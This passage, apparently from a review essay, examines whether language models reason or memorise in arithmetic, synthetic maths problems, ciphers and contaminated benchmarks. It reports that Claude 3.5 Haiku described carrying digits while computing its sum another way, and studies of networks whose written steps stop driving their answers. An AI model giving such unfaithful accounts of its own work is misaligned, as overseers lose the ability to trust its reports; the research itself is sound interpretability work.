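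GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Failing to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found instead that the model gives high scores to several numbers with the correct last digit. It reads the 10-hour clock correctly but the 100-hour clock less well.

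These tests are needed because clock-like patterns alone prove little. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network. Its period-10 pattern was stronger than that of a transformer of similar size, but a probe could recover a number's last digit from the LSTM no better than chance.

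The most important step remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that neurons in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum, but they could not find the calculation that does it and only hypothesize that it uses the trigonometric formulas. Their account also fits Llama 3.1 less well, although that model is by far the most accurate of the three, and they think it probably uses a modified method. In GPT-J, the activations change abruptly at 100, so numbers such as 226 may need a separate explanation.

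### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. The response of a neuron that detects even answers repeats every 2 numbers, and that of one that detects answers ending in 8 repeats every 10, so both neurons could be parts of a clock. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be part of a clock with a much longer period. Nikankin and colleagues had already acknowledged that addition involves periodic patterns, but regarded them as only one part of a more complex mechanism.

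*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the accounts fit together. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 that perform much of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer, more than 99% of the total, cut it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to particular combinations of inputs, as a heuristic would. It also pushes the network's activations in a fixed direction on the clock that has the same period, and it pushes harder when it is more active. For 18 + 4, the pushes within each group add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on that group's clock, which is 2 on the 5-hour clock.

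The group with a period of 2 has two neurons, which together distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only those two, the model shifted some probability from the correct answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity. Nikankin and colleagues might call each of these neurons a heuristic for odd or even answers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would see a 2-hour clock.

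On this evidence, the two accounts mostly describe the same process in Llama 3.1 at two levels. Individual neurons behave like rules of thumb, and groups of them carry out a rotation. But the match isn't complete. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued include remainders on division by 3, 7 and 13, which fit none of the clocks. The rules also cover multiplication and division, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Feucht and colleagues had to make the clock signals ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answers reliably, which suggests that other signals contribute.

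A third possibility is that the models do column addition and carry. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. By layer 19, the probes detected almost perfectly whether a sum of three-digit numbers involved a carry in the units, tens or hundreds. Yan takes the order in which different kinds of information appear as evidence that the model computes sums rather than memorising them. This is weaker evidence that the model carries, because a probe could detect the carry in 37 + 48 from the two numbers and their sum, even if the model never used the carry.

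### Months, word problems and code

If the model has a general procedure for adding, it should use it for more than sums written in digits. Feucht and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is six months after August?" Llama 3.1 adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle count six places round. It uses the same neurons for days of the week, hours and ordinary sums.

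Copying activations between prompts confirmed this. Activations from the question about August made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an unrelated sum. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made it answer February to an unrelated question about months.

The model got some month questions wrong, such as "What is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from these questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct total (30 for this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Someone grading only the final answer would miss the correct addition.

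This is the kind of evidence that Shea's account of reasoning requires, because the same components do the same job when the subject changes. It wouldn't satisfy Nwadike and colleagues, who require a search that selects its own steps, because the network follows a fixed routine in a single pass.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the heuristic neurons also work in word problems and Python code. They studied Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found a core of neurons that all three formats share. Accuracy still depended heavily on the format. The smallest model solved 21% of multiplications written as symbols, 48% written as word problems and 73% written as code.

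The researchers then took problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit when it fails, but with different activity.

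The repairs don't show where the failures began. The copied activations come from late in the network, after the model has largely worked out the answer to the same problem. Copying them may therefore supply the answer even if the original mistake was in reading the word problem. The shared neurons also don't behave identically in every format. Only 53.9% of those for addition fitted exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%.

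*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared sums in text with the same sums in images, using Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, slightly above the usual limit for small models. The researchers looked for the parts of the model's activations that determine the answer. The parts they found for text were about half as effective for images as the parts they found for images directly. Rotating and rescaling one set to match the other raised this to 91%. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for text and images, apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

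The clocks matter less in Gemma. The directions most like clocks accounted for 23% of the effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1. One possible reason is that Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama has a single token for every number up to 999. The difference between the models means we can't assume that a newer small model adds the way GPT-J does.

### Whether many rules make an algorithm

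Whether these rules count as an algorithm depends partly on which sums they have to get right. For sums of two-digit numbers, a set of rules could qualify if one rule reliably narrowed the answer to ten consecutive numbers and another reliably gave the last digit, because the two together would always identify the sum. It wouldn't matter that they worked in no particular order. The circuits in a computer chip also do many parts of an addition at the same time, and the chip still follows an algorithm.

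A model that makes mistakes may still be using an algorithm, just as people who make mistakes in column addition are still using the method. A rule that doesn't apply where it should would count against an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found such gaps in neurons that respond to most, but not all, of the problems their rule covers.

The clearest difference from column addition is that a set of clocks can't distinguish numbers that are a full turn of the largest clock apart. If the largest clock has 100 hours, the model needs another way to distinguish 14 from 114. This ambiguity may explain the answers of 114 in the experiments with months.

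If a model failed on numbers larger than the ones it usually processes, we could conclude that its method has a limited range, but it could still have a method within that range, as a calculator with an eight-digit display does. GPT-J's fall from 80.5% to 23% looks like such a failure, but we would need to test both ranges with the same prompts to be sure.

The type of error is more informative. If a model used a lookup table, there would be no reason to expect its answer to a missing sum to be close to the right one. If it used clocks, its wrong answers should be off by 10, as GPT-J's tend to be. *Close enough?* (2026) cites research on much longer sums, of around ten digits, where errors tend to be off by one. The explanation there is that noise pushes an internal signal for the carry across the boundary between two digits. Both types of error suggest a procedure that usually works but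 is vulnerable to noise.

Yan cites two other failures as evidence for heuristics. Models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and they sometimes gave different answers to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A*. The failure with symbols is weak evidence, because the models may have failed to recognise the numbers before they began adding. The different answers are harder to reconcile with clocks, since turning by 37 and then 48 gives the same result as turning by 48 and then 37. The order may matter because some rules apply only to the first number or only to the second, and Nikankin and colleagues found neurons like that. But different attention heads copy the two numbers, so the order could also matter because one head is less reliable than the other.

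The description "neither memorisation nor a robust algorithm" is therefore fair if a robust algorithm has to work for numbers of any length. Within their usual range, the Llama models seem to add using a general but noisy procedure whose parts look like heuristics when examined one at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark somewhat overstate their findings when they say that the models "implement complex mathematical algorithms", because they haven't found the step that produces the sum.

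### Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition

The researchers in these experiments did not ask the models how they had added. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers did ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size the company has not published. They also traced how the model works out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They found several paths working in parallel, rather than a large memorised table of sums or the school method. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another works out its last digit exactly. An estimate in the low to mid 90s and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

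This resembles both accounts of the smaller models in having a rough estimate of size and a precise last digit, but it doesn't show that Claude uses a helix.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. In that method, 6 + 9 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. These steps are valid and give the right answer, but the model didn't use them to reach it, so its explanation was unfaithful.

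Anthropic suggests that the model's ability to explain arithmetic and its ability to do it come from different parts of the training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, which usually mention carrying. It has to develop its own internal method for doing the arithmetic, because the text it learns from doesn't show how a network could do it.

Unlike the written step in the 15% example, Claude's explanation contained no visible error, and only looking inside the network showed that it didn't describe the calculation. The model had still computed the answer, so a false explanation doesn't show that a model merely recalled its answer.

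Claude gave this explanation after it had already answered, so it is more like the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings than like a chain of thought. A chain of thought can be more accurate. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem, it wrote the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found that step inside the network too. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

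## Small models trained from scratch on invented problems

The models in the arithmetic experiments had learned from huge amounts of text that nobody has fully catalogued, so any correct answer might have been in it. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by inventing a type of problem, writing a program that generates millions of examples, and training a small network only on those examples. They know everything the network has seen, so they can test it on problems that were not in its training data. They also know the full structure of each problem, so a program can check every step of a solution.

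Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, took this approach to school maths. They note that GSM8K's training set has only about 7,500 problems, too few to train a language model from scratch, and that GPT-4's imitations of those problems may follow only a few patterns. Their program generates problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. Some sentences give a number and some define one quantity in terms of several others, and the program shuffles them. The network also has to learn which items belong to which category, because a question may be about the total number of backpacks in a school even when no sentence defines that total. As in the word problems of Puduppully and colleagues, numbers wrap around to 0 after 22.

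The main network was a lightly modified version of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. The harder of its two training sets had solutions of up to 21 operations. Problems of that length have at least 90 trillion solution patterns, even ignoring names and numbers, far more than the network could store. The researchers also reserved some patterns for testing, so no test problem shared its pattern with a training problem.

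The table shows how often the network got every step of a solution right. Each figure is the best result across two training runs and two ways of choosing tokens.

| Operations in the solution | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| 21 (the longest in training) | 99.5% |
| 28 | 96.0% |
| 30 | 91.0% |
| 32 | 84.3% |

Stored answers can't explain these results, but the network also hadn't learned a method that works equally well at any length. If every operation carried the same small risk of error, accuracy would fall only from 99.5% at 21 operations to about 99.2% at 32. It fell to 84.3%, so errors were about 20 times as common per operation in the longer problems.

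### Planning before the first step

Ye and colleagues give a small example of a problem with an irrelevant quantity. In it, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution is to calculate X = 5 and then Y = 7. E is 8, but Y doesn't depend on it.

| Quantity | Does the answer depend on it? | Can the network compute it at the start? | Can it once X is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
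| X | Yes | Yes | Already done |
| E | No | No | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | Yes |

After writing X = 5, the network could compute either E or Y. If it wrote down whatever it could compute, it would often include E = 8 and still reach the right answer.

On ordinary test problems, the network's correct solutions contained an average of 0.00 unnecessary operations, to two decimal places. The training solutions had none either, so it isn't surprising that the network learned to leave them out, but it is less obvious how it could tell which operations were unnecessary. A person would usually work backwards from the question, perhaps on paper, noting that Y needs X and that X needs only numbers. The network writes no such notes, so it has to separate the relevant quantities from the irrelevant ones internally.

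To look for this, the researchers cut the text off at some point, added the name of a quantity, and probed the network's last layer for facts about that quantity. Different probes checked whether the answer depends on the quantity, whether the network had already computed it, what its value was, and whether the network could compute it next.

After the network had read the question but before it had written any steps, the relevance probe was correct for 99.6% of quantities in 21-operation problems and 95.5% in 32-operation ones. In the small example, this would mean the network's activations already distinguished X and Y from E.

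Another probe predicted whether one quantity depends on another and was correct about 99% of the time, even for quantities that had no bearing on the answer. If the question comes last, working out all the dependencies is useful because the question could be about any of them. But the probe did about as well when the question came first. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that a language model can learn skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data.

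In a harder test, the researchers generated a problem as usual and then replaced the question with one about a different quantity. The network's correct solutions to the longer problems now included about 0.4 unnecessary quantities on average, and for 21-operation problems the relevance probe's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 89.6%. The program that generates the problems creates the relevant quantities first and adds the irrelevant ones afterwards, which may leave patterns in the wording that the network had learned to use. Some of the network's apparent planning on ordinary problems may therefore have been a heuristic, though it kept most of the ability when the question was replaced.

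The number of layers also mattered. A network with 4 very wide layers solved 27.3% of the 32-operation problems, while one with 20 narrow layers and about half as many parameters solved 87.4%. In the 20-layer network, probes could identify quantities one or two links away from the question in the early layers, but more distant ones only in later layers. We would expect this if the network traces the dependencies backwards, layer by layer. It also fits Nwadike and colleagues' point about the limits of a single pass.

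The written solution includes none of this planning. A chain of thought can leave out part of the work even when it has no errors and the network uses it at every step.

### Mistakes that the probes foresee

The probes also predicted some of the network's mistakes. In the test with replaced questions, the network's correct solutions to 32-operation problems included 1,566 unnecessary quantities. Before the network wrote its first step, the relevance probe had wrongly marked 76% of these as relevant, compared with an error rate of 8% over all quantities in such problems. In the small example, this would be like the probe marking E as relevant before the network wrote E = 8.

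A second kind of mistake is trying to compute a quantity too early, such as Y before X. The researchers found the first wrong quantity in each failed solution to an ordinary 32-operation problem, then checked the results of a probe applied just before each sentence. In 53% of cases, the probe had wrongly indicated that the network should compute that quantity next, compared with an error rate of 1.7% over all quantities. This is good evidence that many of the mistakes came from the network's internal state rather than an unlucky choice of token.

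Using the probes to predict mistakes would be harder. Ye and colleagues report what share of mistakes followed a wrong reading, but not what share of wrong readings led to a mistake. Suppose a problem has 30 quantities and its solution has 20 sentences. Checking every quantity before every sentence takes 600 readings. At an error rate of 1.7%, about ten of them would be wrong, yet the network solves most such problems.

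Another reason for caution is that the probes might do some of the calculation themselves. Each one includes a small trainable change to the network's input as well as the usual classifier, and the researchers trained it for 100,000 steps. The same probes did much worse on an untrained network, which shows that they can't do the whole calculation alone, but they might still complete one that the trained network had only begun.

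Some of the accuracies are less impressive than they look because the correct answer is usually "no". A probe that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time about dependencies and 92% of the time about whether a quantity should come next. The researchers therefore report accuracy on the "yes" cases separately. In 32-operation problems, the probe still identified 90% of the quantities that the network should compute next.

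The main gap is that the researchers didn't use patching to check whether the network relies on what the probes read. A confusing problem might mislead the probe and the network separately. The researchers could test this by changing the activations to mark E as relevant and seeing whether the network then writes E = 8.

### How a network learns to ignore its own steps

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) studies networks that stop using their written steps as they train. The networks have three layers and about 600,000 parameters. Each problem has the form *a* × *b* − *c*, with all arithmetic modulo 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around. The network writes one intermediate step, *d* − *c*, where *d* is the product of *a* and *b*, and then the answer. For example, it reads 2 × 9 − 19, writes 18 − 19, and answers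 96, because −1 wraps around to 96.

The researchers damaged some training examples. With probability ε₁, they replaced *a* or *b* in the question with a random number. With probability ε₂, they replaced *d* in the written step. They always kept the correct final answer to the original problem. A damaged example might read 2 × 9 − 19, then 40 − 19, then 96.

They use two definitions of faithfulness. Under the first, a chain is faithful if both the step and the answer are correct, which is a test of validity. The second is about reliance, and requires changing the step. If *f* gives the correct answer to a question and *f*₂ gives the correct result of a written step, the two extremes are

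stepwise: answer = *f*₂(step), whatever the question

skip-step: answer = *f*(question), whatever the step

If someone changes 18 − 19 to 30 − 19, a stepwise network answers 11, but a skip-step network still answers 96. Under the second definition, a network is perfectly faithful if it always writes the correct step and takes its answer from it.

With error-free training data, either method would have given perfect answers, yet the networks learned the stepwise one. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler rule, since answering from the written step takes one operation and answering from the question takes two. In support, they found that the shorter expression still determined the answer when it came before the longer one. Networks also tolerated more errors in the steps when the questions were longer, though that experiment also used a smaller clock, of 29 hours.

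Errors in the steps made little difference until they passed a threshold, beyond which the models' reliance on the steps fell sharply. The threshold depended on how many errors the questions contained. The table shows three combinations of error rates, and its third column is calculated from those rates, ignoring coincidences.

| Errors in questions (ε₁) | Errors in steps (ε₂) | When they disagree, how often the question is right | Method at the end of training |
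|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 91% | Skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | Mixed |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | Stepwise |

In the top row, ignoring the step was right because the question predicted the answer much better than the step did. Training on swapped traces, as in the maze experiments, is an extreme case in which the trace never reliably predicts the answer.

The network in the top row went through four stages. First, it learned the format, within about 1,000 training steps. It then took its answers from the written step and was right about 90% of the time, matching the share of written steps that were undamaged. In the third stage, it gave the shared answer when the question and the written step agreed, and spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they didn't. Finally, it took its answers from the question, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. Accuracy alone would not have shown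 that the written step no longer affected the answer.

Wang and colleagues describe the third stage as a form of self-verification. The network detects the conflict but doesn't use it well, because it treats all 97 numbers alike. When errors are equally common in questions and steps, the best response to a disagreement would be to give each of the two candidate answers a probability of about 47%. The researchers found that the network trained on such data got stuck in this stage.

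A network with five layers moved to the skip-step method within about 10,000 training steps and barely showed the earlier stages. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that very large models often rely less on their steps. Training sets that differed only in their random numbers sometimes led to different final stages.

The researchers also report that networks rely less on their steps when a problem offers a shortcut. The questions had the form (*a* − *b*) × *c* on a 38-hour clock, and the shortcut cases were those where *c* was 0, 2 or 19. The evidence is weak because when *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, and when *c* is 19, half of all possible changes to the step leave the answer the same. A network that relied completely on its steps would therefore also seem to ignore them in many of these cases.

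A small model stops basing its answer on its reasoning steps only if the steps in its training data are a less reliable guide to the answer than the question is, training lasts long enough for it to learn this, and it can do the whole calculation without them. It can do two operations in a single pass, but it can't track two dozen swaps of boxes that way, however unreliable the steps in its training data were.

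### A cipher that worked only on familiar combinations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much more negative conclusion than Ye and colleagues. They trained networks on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the network writes the string in between.

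On combinations it had seen in training, the network was right 100% of the time. The table shows what happened on new ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the network carried out the first move correctly but then seems to have replaced the letters, as it had always done after a move in training. Its few right answers were coincidences, because for a string such as ANAN, replacing the letters and moving the first letter both give NANA. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table.

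In the second row, the network gave the right answer with the wrong steps on every problem. Asked to move and then replace, it replaced first and moved second. The order doesn't affect the result, so APPL became CCYN either way. Zhao and colleagues call this unfaithful, but the written steps may not hide how the network got its answer. The intermediate string it wrote does lead to the answer, and the network may well have used it. When the researchers used a pair of operations whose order does matter, the network no longer gave right answers.

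Changing the length of the strings caused similar failures. A network trained only on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter ones right, and tended to produce four letters anyway. The researchers call the apparent logic of chains of thought "a brittle mirage" and conclude that the chains reproduce patterns from the training data.

Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the failures of such tiny models, because larger ones fail too. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and all of them failed in similar ways. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, which is above the usual limit for small models. Both were perfect on familiar combinations, but Llama 3 got only 8.5% of the new ones right and Qwen3 only 0.01%.

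The training data are a better explanation. In the first row of the table, the second operation was always a replacement whenever the first was a move, so the network could ignore the second instruction after a move and still get every training problem right. Similarly, if a network is trained only on four-letter strings, nothing in its data shows that strings come in other lengths. The networks in Ye and colleagues' work were trained on an enormous variety of patterns and on solutions of many lengths, so a fixed template would have failed constantly during training.

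Two of Zhao and colleagues' own results support this explanation. Their networks handled new text lengths better after training on a range of lengths. They also learned a new combination quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the additional training data. The researchers see this as a patch that slightly extends what the training data covers. But the network then handled many strings it had never seen with that combination, so it had learned a rule for the combination rather than a list of answers.

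Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen doesn't fully answer the objection either. The researchers trained them on about 3 million examples in the same narrow format (24,000 steps with batches of 128), which could teach a capable model the same shortcut. The results are a useful warning about what narrow training can do to a pretrained model, but they don't show how the model reasoned beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. With high probability, they show,

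test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

where *B* is the largest possible error and Δ measures the difference between the training and test problems, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. This sets a ceiling on the error and doesn't predict that the error will be high. When Δ is 1, the ceiling is at least 2*B*, twice the largest error that could ever occur, so it excludes nothing. The 32-operation problems of Ye and colleagues have no overlap with their training problems, so Δ is 1, and the network still solved 84.3% of them.

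The cipher experiments show that perfect chains on familiar problems are weak evidence that a network has learned a general procedure. It can carry out each operation correctly in every combination it has seen without having learned to follow the instructions separately.

### Proofs that help and proofs that never end

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) comes closer to ordinary small language models because it starts from pretrained ones. It fine-tunes models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether logical statements are true. Some of its most informative results come from two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One answers immediately, and the other first writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Both train on statements with shorter proofs and are tested on statements with longer ones.

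Whether the written proofs helped depended on the type of statement. For varied statements that use "and", "or" and "if", the 7-billion-parameter model was right 82% of the time with proofs and 69% without. Both versions in this comparison started from the same model, which had already been trained on proofs. In a separate experiment, the model did worse with proofs on statements about whether a given number of pigeons can fit into a given number of holes without sharing. These statements can require very long proofs, and the model scored 37% with proofs and 83% without.

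Most of that gap came from unfinished proofs. In about half of its attempts at the pigeon problems, the proof-writing version ran out of space before giving an answer. The direct version may have succeeded by recognising problems whose answers it had already seen, because the 51,000 pigeon statements are different bracketings of only 36 underlying problems.

Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a one-layer network trained from scratch. The network had to determine whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. When there were many different chains, listing the whole chain before answering helped it with longer distances. But doubling the network's width let it learn chains about twice as long when it answered directly, and only about 1.4 times as long when it wrote the list. They attribute the smaller gain to a long list diluting the information the network needs for its answer.

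They also checked the 7-billion-parameter model's proofs on 100 statements of each type. For statements built only from "if", 39% of its correct answers came with a fully correct trace. For simple questions about whether an item is in a list, the figure was 90.5%. The check is strict, since one wrong line in an abandoned attempt fails the whole trace, and a true-or-false answer can easily be right by luck. Still, the difference shows how much the task can affect whether correct answers come with valid steps.

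### How much carries over to ordinary models

The results about what a small network can do carry over best. If a network with about 100 million parameters can identify the relevant quantities and write out long, valid solutions to problems it has never seen, then a model with several billion parameters isn't too small to reason in this way. This doesn't show that such a model does so on GSM8K, because Ye and colleagues gave their network a practically unlimited supply of problems of one kind, all with perfect solutions, whereas ordinary text contains few such problems and many mistakes. They note that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in 2024, also computed irrelevant quantities and tried to compute others too early, but they couldn't examine those models' activations to find out whether the cause was the same.

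Failures in these models are harder to generalize to pretrained models. A network that has seen three combinations of two operations may fail on the fourth because its training data lacked variety, and ordinary text is far more varied. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings of letters may miss much of the richness of natural language. Their results apply most directly to a small model fine-tuned on a narrow set of solutions with a fixed layout. For pretrained models in general, direct evidence such as the addition circuits and the box swaps should count for more.

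Wang and colleagues' account is plausible for ordinary models, because people do publish correct answers with faulty working. But nobody knows how common such errors are in the training text, and real errors aren't random replacements. Researchers could test the account by training a small model on solutions with correct answers and flawed steps. This should make the model's answers depend less on its steps, provided it can answer without them. In the distillation study by Jiang and colleagues, the teacher also made mistakes, but the student's answers became less settled before it wrote its steps, the opposite of what the account would suggest. However, many of the medical questions may have been too hard for the student to answer without steps, and the researchers didn't edit the steps to see whether the answers changed.

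## Correct answers that may have been in the training data

An ordinary small model, unlike a network trained only on invented problems, may have seen its test questions during training. Benchmark questions are on public websites, often next to their solutions, and a small model could easily store the answers to a whole test. The best-studied case is the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

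### Completing a question from its first words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination by showing models only the beginning of each question. One question was how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* must divide 24, which has seven divisors above 1. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, followed by a solution and the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

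The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly. For comparison, it includes a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after all three models were released.

| Test | Share of the question shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80% | 65.8% | 40.2% | 17.8% |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500 | 40% | 39.2% | 8.2% | 0.6% |
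| LiveMathBench | 80% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 40% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 63.8% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given 80% of each question's text, 53.6% when given 60%, and 41.2% when given 40%. Llama answered 2.4% correctly when given 60%. On LiveMathBench, with 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

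Some endings are easy to guess, which is presumably why Llama could complete 17.8% of the questions from most of their text. But it is hard to see how a model could reproduce 39% of the questions from less than half of their text without having trained on them. This is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the answers, because once it had reproduced a question, it could work out the answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had seen solutions too, because its own solutions were coherent and sometimes included working Python code.

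### Training on random rewards

Contamination matters here because of an odd result from a month earlier. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on other maths problems, replacing the usual reward for a correct answer with less informative ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
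|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models of similar size gained little from the wrong or random rewards, and some got worse.

A coin toss can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the extra correct answers. That could have been the answers themselves or a skill it wasn't using often enough.

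One comparison, using questions from the American mathematics competition AIME, suggests that the model was recalling stored answers. On the 2024 questions, wrong and random rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model's training data, every reward other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But the versions used here have only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points and the difference between the two years is only two or three questions.

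Shao and colleagues put more weight on a skill, solving problems by writing code. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (The paper also gives the accuracy without code as 35.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Across different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model had switched from words to code.

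They then made the model begin every solution with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered the score of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Much of the gain therefore didn't require new knowledge, but writing code may have helped the model recall answers as well as compute them. In one example, the model was asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program, then the output 10.816653826391969, then the correct answer, 3√13. The decimal is right to 16 digits, but none of the written steps calculates them. That number may well have been in the training data as the output of a real program.

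Part of the gain may also have come from how the researchers asked the questions. Wu and colleagues found that, before this training, the model scored much higher without the official chat template, and that most of the apparent improvement from training only brought it up to that level. Shao and colleagues found that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could sometimes raise the score. The starting score of 49.4% therefore understates what the model could already do.

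### Attempts to separate memory from skill

To test the skill explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions of 5 and 10 steps and trained the model on them. The model improved steadily when rewarded for accuracy. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier results.

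The experiment doesn't fully support this claim. The expressions mix fractions, squares and cubes, and have answers such as 6490.42220471333, so they mainly test long calculations. MATH-500 problems are often hard because the solver has to find a method. Random rewards might bring out a habit that helps with MATH-500 problems but not with long calculations.

It is also unclear how random rewards could favour one habit over another. The training method clips each update so that a token's probability can change only by a limited amount, typically 20% of its previous value. A token at 50% can rise only to 60%, but the limit for a token at 85% is 102%, which it can never reach. Shao and Wu think this favours what the model already tends to write. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the effect of clipping was at least 17 times smaller than the rest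 of the training signal. In their runs, the same Qwen model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it.

Chen and colleagues also argue that random rewards can help without contamination. Their example is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 training steps. But they say that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this example can't rule out contamination as the cause.

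In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling answers after training with spurious rewards. They studied 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before the training and right afterwards. A probe in layer 19 estimated whether the model was recalling an answer, and when the probe's score was high, the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. They did this on 79 questions, and 19 answers became wrong again.

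That leaves 109 of the new successes intact. Yan and colleagues think the recall mechanism is partly spread across the network, so some of these successes may depend on memories elsewhere, but this test doesn't show that they do. Yan and colleagues also assume part of their conclusion, because they treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would be equally true of a question the model solved with a method it had begun to use more often. The intervention changed almost nothing on newer tests, but the researchers had set the probe's threshold so that it would rarely trigger on uncontaminated questions.

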